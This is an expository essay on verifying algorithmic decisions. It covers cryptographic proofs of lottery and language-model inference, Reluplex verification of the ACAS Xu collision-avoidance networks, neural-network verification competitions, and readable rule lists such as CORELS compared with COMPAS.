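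The proof doesn't show that the list of entries is genuine. Officials could add people who do not exist and give away any places they win. In the small lottery, each invented entry would have the same 1 in 5 chance as a real one, and the proof would still be valid. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and point to methods from secure electronic voting, but they call the problem technically nontrivial.

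The proof would not have caught the 2011 coding error either. If the department had committed to the faulty program, it could have correctly proved that this program picked people from the first two days. Kroll and his co-authors leave it to an oversight body to check that the code carries out the law. Committing early would at least have given such a body a fixed version to examine. The Office of Inspector General found that the department had not involved its own independent testing team.

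### The same proof for a neural network

In the same way, the department could seal a neural network and prove that it produced the results, because a network with fixed weights is also a function that turns inputs into outputs. Like lottery applicants, people who use a commercial chatbot receive a result and can't see what produced it. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues observe that a provider might secretly use a smaller model to save money. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it.

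The main obstacle has been the computing time that proofs require, which is falling. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that zkCNN, an early system, took 88.3 seconds to prove one run of VGG-16, an image classifier with 15 million adjustable numbers, and that zkPyTorch, a later system, took 2.2 seconds. Language models are much larger. The figures below come from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). A token is a word or part of a word.

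| System | Language model | Text covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | the same | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion | windows of 1,024 tokens | about 111 tokens per second |

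These times come from different hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports a rerun of zkLLM's public code on another graphics card, in which 32 layers took 25.5 minutes, nearly twice the published time for the 13-billion-weight model. Still, proving has become much faster since 2024. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token. Proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public prices for graphics processors, and takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the same tokens. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. At these rates, a provider could afford to prove a disputed answer, but probably not every answer.

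Spot checks take less computation than full proofs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to a record of all the activations and then reveals only those along a path through the network, so the rest of the network isn't checked. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of a model with 7 billion weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the computation in only a sample of the layers, on models of up to 70 billion weights.

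A network's arithmetic needs special treatment. Language models usually run on rounded decimal numbers, and the result can change slightly depending on the order in which the computer adds them. A proof needs exactly one correct answer, so Solberg converts the model to whole numbers. On a standard collection of text, the converted Qwen2.5-32B has the same most probable next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Two related models lost at most 1.6 points on a test of general knowledge after conversion. The provider has to run the converted model because the proof does not apply to the original.

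Like the small lottery, Sable works with remainders because they are fast to compute. In arithmetic modulo 11, 12 and 1 are the same, so a cheating provider could pass off one as the other. Sable's modulus is a prime of about 2.1 billion, and Solberg proves that none of the sums in the model can grow large enough to allow this.

A Sable proof shows that the converted model with this commitment, given this prompt and this random seed, produced exactly these tokens and stopped where it should have. FlashProve's default setting checks only a single token and would not detect that the provider had cut a reply short. But FlashProve hides the weights, while each Sable proof reveals a little about them. About 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a secret model, so Solberg intends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

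Such proofs don't establish that the answer is true or that the model is good. A company could provide some evidence that its model is good by proving that it achieved a certain test score, while keeping the model secret, but someone would still have to judge whether the test was good. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers proofs of testing, as well as proofs of training and of individual outputs.

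The reasons for a decision also stay hidden. A bank could commit to the one-unit loan network and prove that it had computed every decision correctly, including the loan to the millionaire with a missed payment. Every refused applicant would know that the bank had used the same procedure for everyone, but nobody outside the bank would learn about the flaw.

An agency can also prove some facts about how a decision would have changed if an input had been different. To show that an applicant's credit score doesn't depend on her recorded gender, Kroll and colleagues suggest running the software again with the gender reversed and proving that the score is the same. This would work on a neural network too, with roughly double the computation. But the second run wouldn't change other inputs that can stand in for gender, such as time spent in previous jobs. Proving something about every possible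 applicant requires different methods, such as the ones engineers have applied to aircraft collision avoidance.

Kroll and his co-authors see a further difficulty with learned models. A court can compare the visa lottery's code with a legal rule, but a learned model has no such rule, so policymakers have to decide which properties they want proved. Some models also keep learning after each decision, so the operator would need a new commitment for every version.

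### Whether opacity is a choice

In a later paper, *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues more broadly that no computer system is wholly inscrutable, because people can understand it in two ways. They can study its design, including what its builders wanted it to do, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested it. They can also study its inputs, its outputs and what happens to the people it affects. Whoever puts a system to use has decided that it is fit for some purpose, and others can demand the reasons. Kroll calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice. If a system stays opaque, he blames the balance of power between its controllers and everyone else.

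The visa lottery supports his view. The department used random numbers that no one could reproduce, although a lottery does not require them. The inspectors also explained the 2011 failure largely by studying the design process. They went through records and interviewed staff to find out who had ordered the new program and what the contractor had tested.

Jenna Burrell argued in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) that one kind of opacity would remain even after full disclosure to experts. She distinguishes it from deliberate secrecy and from most people's inability to read code. It arises because machine learning optimises over very many dimensions at once, and people do not reason that way. One of her examples is a spam filter that gives each word a weight and ignores word order. A person who gets an email from a stranger offering a share of a fortune recognises a familiar type of fraud.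 The filter adds up the weights of the separate words, so a list of the heaviest words does not provide the kind of reason the person would give.

Kroll replies to the general argument from complexity in a footnote, pointing out that aviation systems are complex yet come with robust guarantees of safety. This is a good reason to think that people can trust a system no one fully understands, but it doesn't show that they understand it. The guarantees are possible because engineers can say in advance what a plane's control surfaces must do when the pilot moves a control, and nobody has a comparable specification for recognising fraud in an email.

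In another of Kroll's examples, a lender's model learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes. Kroll says the lender should reject such a model, since nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. The lender can easily do this if "quality of clothing" is a column in its data. If the model works from video interviews, the lender may not know that clothing matters, and would have to think of the possibility and test for it. Kroll recommends such experiments, but until someone runs them, the lender knows as little as the borrower about the role of clothing, and the balance of power between them doesn't explain why. Similarly, no one was withholding information from Lillicrap and Kording when they failed to understand trained networks.

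Kroll is right that the lender is responsible for the model it chose to use, even if it doesn't know how the model works. Burrell is right that the lender may really not understand the model, and that disclosure alone would not fix this. The mismatch she describes is a matter of degree, because it depends on whether the weights happen to correspond to anything people have words for, as they do in the two-unit loan network. Kroll concedes that learned models are generally hard to understand mechanically, but calls this barrier illusory because the people in control could have built something else. How much that helps depends on whether a more readable system would do the job about as well, which varies by task.

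## Proving that an aircraft collision-avoidance network meets its specification

The visa lottery's proofs concern a single run, whereas formal verification aims at a proof about every run that a specification covers, including runs that have not happened yet. Take a program that returns the larger of two numbers:

if a > b, return a; otherwise return b

The specification requires the result to equal a or b and to be no smaller than either. If a and b are 64-bit whole numbers, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, far too many to test. The proof needs only two cases. If a > b, the program returns a, which is larger than b. Otherwise it returns b, which is at least as large as a.

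Larger programs have loops and parts that share memory, so people have to find statements that stay true at every step and prove each one. A well-known program verified this way is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system, which controls other programs' use of the processor and memory). Verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

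Nobody has to read all those lines to trust the proof, because a small program called a proof checker rejects it if any step is invalid. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs an ideal job for language models. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the language model Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are pieces of code that other programs reuse. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tries to crash them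 with huge numbers of generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 entry points for these tests, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the compiled code always exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs don't show that the output is correct beyond what those internal checks test, so an image library could pass even if it decoded every picture upside down.

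This is one reason formally verified systems can still have bugs, as Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing the specification and choosing the assumptions.

### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises when to turn. Its designers computed the best advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. That is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give wrong advice on inputs that fall between the tested ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and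 colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of a prototype of these networks.

The system uses seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. A separate network covers each combination of nine times and five kinds of previous advice, so each network takes only the other five quantities as inputs. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers.

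Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. The third concerns an intruder almost directly ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying towards the aircraft, with both moving at 960 feet per second or more. In that case, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score. The eighth concerns an intruder behind and to the right, flying in roughly the same direction, 100 seconds before vertical separation is lost. If the previous advice was "weak left", the network must either repeat it or switch to "clear of conflict".

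### Why a network has so many cases

A ReLU unit is like the "if" in the program above, since it treats positive and negative inputs differently. Consider a network with two of them:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

The simplest method for finding an upper limit on y, interval bounds, works forward through the network and keeps only the smallest and largest possible value of each unit. Each unit here lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This limit is correct but higher than necessary, because interval bounds ignore the fact that both units depend on the same x and can't both be 1. Splitting on the sign of x gives the exact answer. If x is positive or zero, the first unit is x and the second is 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, y = −x, which is also at most 1.

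With n units there may be 2ⁿ cases, because each unit can be on or off. For the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Better bounds can sometimes make splitting unnecessary. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. Adding these two bounds cancels x, so ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1. This method is called linear bound propagation, and most of the fastest verifiers now combine it with splitting.

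No trick is known that works quickly on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means two things. If someone claims that an input violates the property, it is quick to check, because anyone can run the network on that input. But finding a violation is as hard as the hardest problems of this kind, which include many scheduling problems and logic puzzles, and nobody has a method that solves all of those quickly. The proof builds logic out of ReLU units. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

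1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 0 when all three are 0, and 1 otherwise, so it computes "a or b or c". With enough such pieces, one can turn any puzzle made of these conditions into a network that violates a given property if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

Proving a problem NP-complete doesn't establish how fast the running time must grow. Researchers used to derive stronger lower bounds from the exponential time hypothesis, roughly the conjecture that the hardest of these puzzles need exponentially growing time. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the hypothesis, so bounds that depend on it are no longer safe to use. According to Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026), OpenAI has published its proof and a version written for a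 proof checker, but the result would not provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

### How Reluplex searches for a violation

To check a property with Reluplex, the user describes what a violation would look like. If the program finds an input that fits the description, that input disproves the property. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to find numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts with values that may break some of the limits and adjusts them one at a time until all the limits are met or it is clear that they can't be. A ReLU is not linear, so Reluplex gives each unit two variables, for the values before and after the ReLU, and temporarily allows assignments in which the second is not the ReLU of the first. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the two-unit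 network above by checking whether an x between 0 and 1 can produce a y between 0.5 and 1.

1. All variables start at 0. This makes y too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. Since y is the sum of the two units' outputs, Reluplex sets the first output to 0.5.
3. The first unit's value before the ReLU is still 0, which doesn't match an output of 0.5, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
4. That value is supposed to equal x, so x becomes 0.5.
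5. The second unit's value before the ReLU is −x, so it becomes −0.5. Its output should then be 0, and it already is.

All the values are now consistent, so x = 0.5 is a solution, and Reluplex found it without splitting any unit into cases. In the ACAS Xu experiments, it split a unit only after trying to repair it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, and a unit whose input can no longer change sign doesn't need to be split. Often, Reluplex had to split only about 10% of the units.

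Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each. Four logic solvers each solved at most two queries, and the optimisation program Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds. The ten properties were harder to check. Six held on every network tested, and the table shows the other four and the third property.

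| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | holds on 41, no answer on 4 | about 110 hours for the 41 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | holds on 1, fails on 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. If the intruder is ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" never has the best score | 42 | holds on all | 7.8 hours |
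| 7. If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | no answer | time limit reached |
| 8. After "weak left", with large vertical separation, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | fails | 11.1 hours |

Proving the third property took about 11 minutes per network, and each proof covers infinitely many situations, more than any set of tests could. But these situations are all similar, because the two aircraft are always at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at more than 1,900 feet per second. They will pass each other in less than a second. The proof rules out a bad output at that moment, but it doesn't show that the network gave a warning in time.

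Katz and colleagues also tested robustness, meaning that the advice stays the same when every input changes by at most δ. For one starting point, they proved this for δ = 0.01 in six seconds and for δ = 0.1 in four hours. For another, they found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advice and proved that no change of up to 0.025 would.

### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers have held an annual competition for neural network verifiers since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. ACAS Xu is still one of the benchmarks, with 186 queries. Some of these queries originally took days, and each now has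 a time limit of 116 seconds.

The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bound propagation and splitting on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. The second-place tool, vibecheck, solved 3,108. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

These percentages depend on what the organisers can reasonably include. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers. The largest network in the competition, a full-size version of the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million, but some of its queries allow only a single pixel to change. The competition's vision transformers share their basic design with language models, but they have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 adjustable numbers. They classify only about 60% of images correctly. Qwen2.5-32B, the language model for which Sable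 can prove a single run, is more than 200 times as large as VGG-16.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. One such network in the competition correctly classifies 57% of a standard set of small photographs. For 35% of the photographs, a verifier can prove that the answer stays correct even if every pixel value changes by up to about 3% of its range.

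### Explaining one decision with a verifier

A verifier can also explain a single decision by finding a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, called an abductive or logic-based explanation. The method starts with every input fixed at its actual value and releases them one by one. After each release, the verifier looks for values of the released inputs that would change the output. If it finds any, the method returns the last released input to its actual value; otherwise, that input stays free.

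Both loan networks refuse the applicant with an income of 40 and one missed payment. In the two-unit network, the income can vary without changing the decision, because one missed payment keeps the score at −0.5 or less for any income. The number of missed payments can't vary as well, since an applicant with a good income and no missed payments gets a loan. The explanation is therefore that the applicant missed one payment. The one-unit network approves someone with an income of 1,030 and one missed payment, so the income can't vary. Neither can the number of missed payments, so the explanation has to include both values. A loan officer who expected the missed payment to be enough would see that something was wrong.

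The explanation depends on which inputs the verifier checks. If it checks only incomes up to 1,000, one missed payment is enough in both networks, and the flaw no longer shows.

No value can be dropped from the resulting set, but releasing the inputs in a different order may lead to a smaller set, and finding the smallest of all is harder. An ACAS Xu network needs only five searches. An image in the VGG-16 benchmark has 150,528 input values, so even at one second per search the method would take nearly 42 hours, and the result would be a list of pixel values. (For a decision tree, such sets are much cheaper to find.)

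### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Many verifiers model the network using exact arithmetic, but the network runs on rounded numbers. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but reordering it as (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A score that is always slightly above zero according to a proof may therefore fall below zero on a real machine.

Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for its own calculations, because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if necessary, but they acknowledge this doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The 2026 competition ran every claimed violation on one fixed version of the software that executes the networks. Ladner and colleagues say this makes the results reproducible, but that the verdict on a borderline case can still depend on the software.

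Verifiers have ordinary bugs as well. In the main track, NeuralSAT gave 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. NeuralSAT still came fourth, even though a wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a right one earns. The organisers would eventually like verifiers to output proofs that a separate checker can confirm, as is already normal for programs.

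### Specifying a pedestrian

Katz and colleagues could write specifications for ACAS Xu because every input has a physical meaning and they had the lookup table for comparison. Even so, they misjudged the second property, which failed on 35 of 36 networks. They later decided that these failures were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advice. The failure of the eighth property was a real discrepancy with the table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. None of the ten properties specifies that the aircraft will not collide. Proving that would also require a description of how aircraft move when they follow the advice, which Katz and colleagues left for future work.

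Specifications are much harder to write when the input comes from a camera. "Brake if there is a pedestrian ahead" is clear to a driver, but the network's input is a grid of pixel values. A formula that picked out exactly the grids that show a pedestrian would already solve the recognition problem, leaving little need for the network. Researchers usually prove robustness instead, which means that tiny changes to a given photograph do not change the label the network gives it. This helps protect against someone who tampers with images. But a person has to supply the correct label for each photograph, and nobody will have labelled the new scenes a car encounters on the road.

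One competition benchmark uses a second network to specify the input images. A generator produces camera images of a vehicle at a requested distance, another network estimates the distance from each image, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the requested distance. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so the meaning of "a vehicle at this distance" also depends on a learned model.

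Another benchmark, safeNLP, is partly about chatbots that have to disclose that they are not human. Its creators took questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and generated variations that keep the meaning. A language model turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the creators drew the smallest box around each group of variations. The verifier then tries to prove that a small network recognises every point in the box as this kind of question. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers or the chatbot's answers. Proving that those answers are honest would require a precise test of whether they agree with what the model internally represents as true, and no such test exists.

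### Proofs as a basis for AI safety

Some researchers want proofs to become the standard for powerful AI despite these difficulties. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, points out that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards and argues that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. It argues that above some level of risk, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. In the approach it proposes, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof, or some weaker quantified guarantee, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For ACAS Xu, the world model would describe how the aircraft move, and the specification would rule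 out collisions.

Proof is attractive because it covers every situation the world model allows, while tests cover only those somebody thought of. Critics reply that the hard part is now getting the world model right. Ice on a sensor can cause a collision even if the equations leave it out, and nobody can describe human society well enough to prove that an AI system's advice will do no harm. A proof based on a poor model might also make people too confident. Supporters answer that a world model can allow for uncertainty instead of making exact predictions, and that AI can help write it.

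The 123 libraries give each side some support. Claude's proofs show that proofs are rapidly getting easier to produce. But these proofs concern crashes and memory errors, which mean much the same for every library, so nobody had to write down what each library is for. The critics' objection is strongest where such a specification is needed, and making proofs easier doesn't answer it.

Developers can sometimes avoid proving anything about the AI system itself. Kleppmann suggests that an AI system should write a program together with a proof that the program is correct, and says he would prefer such code to handwritten code. The network can stay opaque because the user relies only on the program and the proof checker. This works for tasks whose result is a program with a clear specification, but not for a conversation or a medical diagnosis.

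### Proof without understanding

In the late 1970s, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other people read, discuss and reuse its proof. They thought nobody would do the same for long, tedious proofs about programs. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) returns to the old objections now that AI agents write programs that people don't fully understand. Gavran sees this lack of understanding as one reason engineers now want proofs. A proof checker lets them trust a proof without reading it, but they still don't fully understand the program.

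The people who verified seL4 had to work out why each part behaves correctly, because the proof depended on it. Reluplex does not need that understanding. It split cases about 1.5 million times to prove the first property on 41 networks, and someone who read every case would learn that none contains a violation, but not what any of a network's 300 units does. A Reluplex proof is therefore closer to exhaustive testing than to reading the source code. It provides a small piece of what Creel calls functional transparency, since it establishes one fact about what the network does without explaining how. Researchers have constructed other proofs from an understanding of how a small network works.

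Verification also helps with only part of correcting a network. When the eighth property failed, Reluplex supplied an exact input that violated it. But retraining can change every weight, so the engineers would have to prove all the other properties again, and could not tell beforehand which would still hold. By contrast, a programmer who changes the bank's written rule to forgive one missed payment can see that the income condition is still the same.

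## Predicting rearrest with rules a person can read

Training can produce models that are easier to read than the ACAS Xu networks. One four-line model predicts whether people arrested in a Florida county will face new charges, and it does about as well as a commercial product whose formula is secret.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a product that US courts have used in decisions about bail and parole. It turns more than 130 pieces of information into a risk score from 1 to 10. Many come from a questionnaire, with questions about how often the person has moved house and whether a parent ever went to prison. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of people in Broward County with what they did over the next two years, and argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

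Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used ProPublica's records to find out whether a readable model could match COMPAS. Their algorithm, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), learned a list with three conditions and a default:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
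3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

To measure accuracy, they divided the records of 6,907 people into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. The lists were right for 66.5% of people on average. COMPAS was right for 66.0%, if a score of 5 or more counts as predicting a new charge. The gap is much smaller than the variation from one part to another, which was about two percentage points. CORELS also had the advantage of learning from the same county's records.

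Neither result is impressive. Since 46% of the people faced new charges, predicting "no" for everyone would be right 54% of the time. But Angelino and colleagues tried eight other learning algorithms, including more complicated ones such as random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees), and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. Even a list that used only age and prior offences did about as well as COMPAS.

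### Reading the list for flaws

The list is a learned model, but anyone can read and edit it like a program. A woman of 20 with three prior offences meets none of the conditions, so the list predicts no new charge. If she were 21 with the same record, she would meet the second condition and the prediction would change. There seems to be no good reason for this difference. The flaw resembles the one-unit loan network's treatment of the millionaire, but a reader can find this one in a minute and fix it by editing a line.

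The list is readable because people defined its terms beforehand, as they had for MYCIN. They chose columns such as age, sex and prior offences, divided ages into bands, and had a program build about 122 candidate conditions from these. CORELS only selected and ordered the conditions. Like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, the list can provide a trace and a reason, but no justification. Angelino and colleagues warn that such models should not guide policy, because they predict reoffending without showing what causes it.

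A readable model doesn't settle arguments about fairness either. ProPublica's main complaint was that COMPAS more often wrongly predicted new offences for Black defendants than for white ones. The CORELS lists have nearly the same pattern of errors, although none of them mentions race, even when conditions that did were available to the algorithm. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this is because the Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more recorded crimes (4.4, against 2.6 for white defendants). People can still disagree about whether a court should use a record of past arrests and charges in this way, but they can see from the list how the record is used.

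### How CORELS rules out every better list

Older algorithms build a list or tree greedily, by choosing the condition that looks best at each step and never going back. They can't tell how much better another list might have been. CORELS finds the list with the lowest cost, where

cost = share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

and λ (lambda) is a penalty that keeps the list short. In the COMPAS experiments λ was 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 people, to be worth including.

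Trying every list would take too long. With 122 conditions, there are about 25 billion possible lists of five rules alone. In a rule list, the first rule that applies to a person determines the prediction, so later rules can't correct an earlier rule's mistakes. CORELS uses this fact to avoid trying most of the lists.

Suppose there are 1,000 people in the training data, and CORELS scores each list by adding 10 points per rule to its number of errors, so lower scores are better. The best list found so far has three rules and makes 320 errors, for a score of 350. CORELS then evaluates a pair of opening rules that covers 700 people and misclassifies 335 of them. Even if later rules classified the other 300 people perfectly, the score would be at least 335 + 20 = 355. CORELS can therefore discard every list that begins with this pair, including nearly 1.7 million lists of five rules, without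 evaluating any of them.

Two other facts shorten the search further. If two people have identical entries but different outcomes, every list must get one of them wrong, which raises the minimum number of errors. And if two partial lists contain the same conditions in a different order, they leave the same people for later rules, so CORELS needs to keep only the one with fewer errors. When nothing remains to check, CORELS has proved that no list scores better than the best one it found. The proof usually takes much longer than finding the list. On a set of New York police records, CORELS found the best list in 0.008 seconds and needed 70 seconds to rule out the rest.

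The certificate covers only lists built from the candidate conditions, with that penalty and those training records. Tests are still needed to find out whether a neural network would do better, or whether the list will work well on new people. On the New York records, where the task was to predict whether police would find a weapon on someone they searched, three of the other algorithms found more of the weapons than CORELS did but also raised more false alarms.

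### Rudin's argument against black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped build CORELS, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts and hospitals should use models that people can read. She calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and prior offences. She says simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on such data once someone has prepared it carefully.

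She adds that readability can improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The larger gains came when the team could interpret a model, find problems in the data, fix them and train again.

Some of Rudin's objections to COMPAS are practical. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three answers. Judges also need to combine a score with facts it leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and she suspects many judges don't know this. A judge with the CORELS list could see immediately what the list leaves out.

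COMPAS supports Kroll's view that opacity can be a choice. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could understand the model if the company published it. She considers a rule that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

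### Why a good simple model often exists

A table of criminal records leaves out most of what determines whether someone will be arrested again, such as whether they find work or who their friends are. With data this noisy, many different models reach about the same accuracy. Researchers call the set of models whose accuracy is close to the best a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. A large and varied set is more likely to include a simple model. *Falling Trees* (2026) cites several papers that prove that simpler models with competitive accuracy exist for noisy data in tables.

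Rules that are both readable and accurate are hard to find, because a decision tree with just four levels and 20 questions to choose from can take about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ forms. Greedy methods are fast, but *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies that found them one to two percentage points less accurate than the best trees on average, and as many as ten points less accurate on some data. Babbar and colleagues noticed that greedy choices reduce accuracy most near the top of a tree. Their algorithm, SPLIT, searches thoroughly there and greedily further down, which makes it over 100 times faster than exact methods with almost no loss of accuracy.

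Collecting nearly all the good trees, instead of just one, is now also practical. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes an exact method that lists them from best to worst. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an approximate one. On the COMPAS data, PRAXIS took 0.09 seconds to find the trees with up to five levels and a score within 3% of the best, compared with 7 seconds for SORTeD. On a table of 5,000 records with 472 yes-or-no features, PRAXIS took 35 seconds and SORTeD took more than 34 hours. PRAXIS also handled 11 million records of particle collisions in 40 minutes.

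PRAXIS is faster partly because it doesn't guarantee finding every good tree. CORELS discards a partial list only if every possible continuation would score too poorly. PRAXIS quickly builds one reasonable continuation and discards the branch if that one scores too poorly, so it can miss a good tree that would take more work to find. In the tests where Heile and colleagues could compare it with an exact method, PRAXIS found more than 98% of the trees on average.

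With the whole set of near-best trees available, a court could look for one that doesn't use sex, or one with more equal error rates, and know roughly how much accuracy it would give up. But the number of trees can exaggerate how much choice there is. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) found that many of the near-best trees for COMPAS and other data have identical logic and differ only in the order of their questions.

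Differences within the set can matter a great deal to individuals. In about seven of the ten training rounds for COMPAS, CORELS produced a list that predicts no new charge for a 23-year-old man with two prior offences. In the other three, it added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences, and the list predicts that he will be charged again. Each list is readable and provably the best for its training data. They differ only because the researchers set aside a different tenth of the records in each round.

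### Pixels, words and very large trees

For photographs, each column of the table is a pixel. A rule such as "if pixel 3,041 is brighter than 0.6" is easy to follow but doesn't help the reader understand what the picture shows. Individual words have meanings, but a list of rules about them would ignore how they combine, as Burrell's spam filter does. Rudin accepts that neural networks have a large advantage in computer vision and that readability is harder to define there. She argues that designers can still make a network readable in some ways without losing accuracy, for example by having it base its output on similar cases.

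Another approach is to have one network turn the image into named objects, which a readable model then uses as input. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that recent readable models for playing video games depend on such a network. A rule may then begin "if the ball is to the left of the paddle", but nobody can read how the network located the ball.

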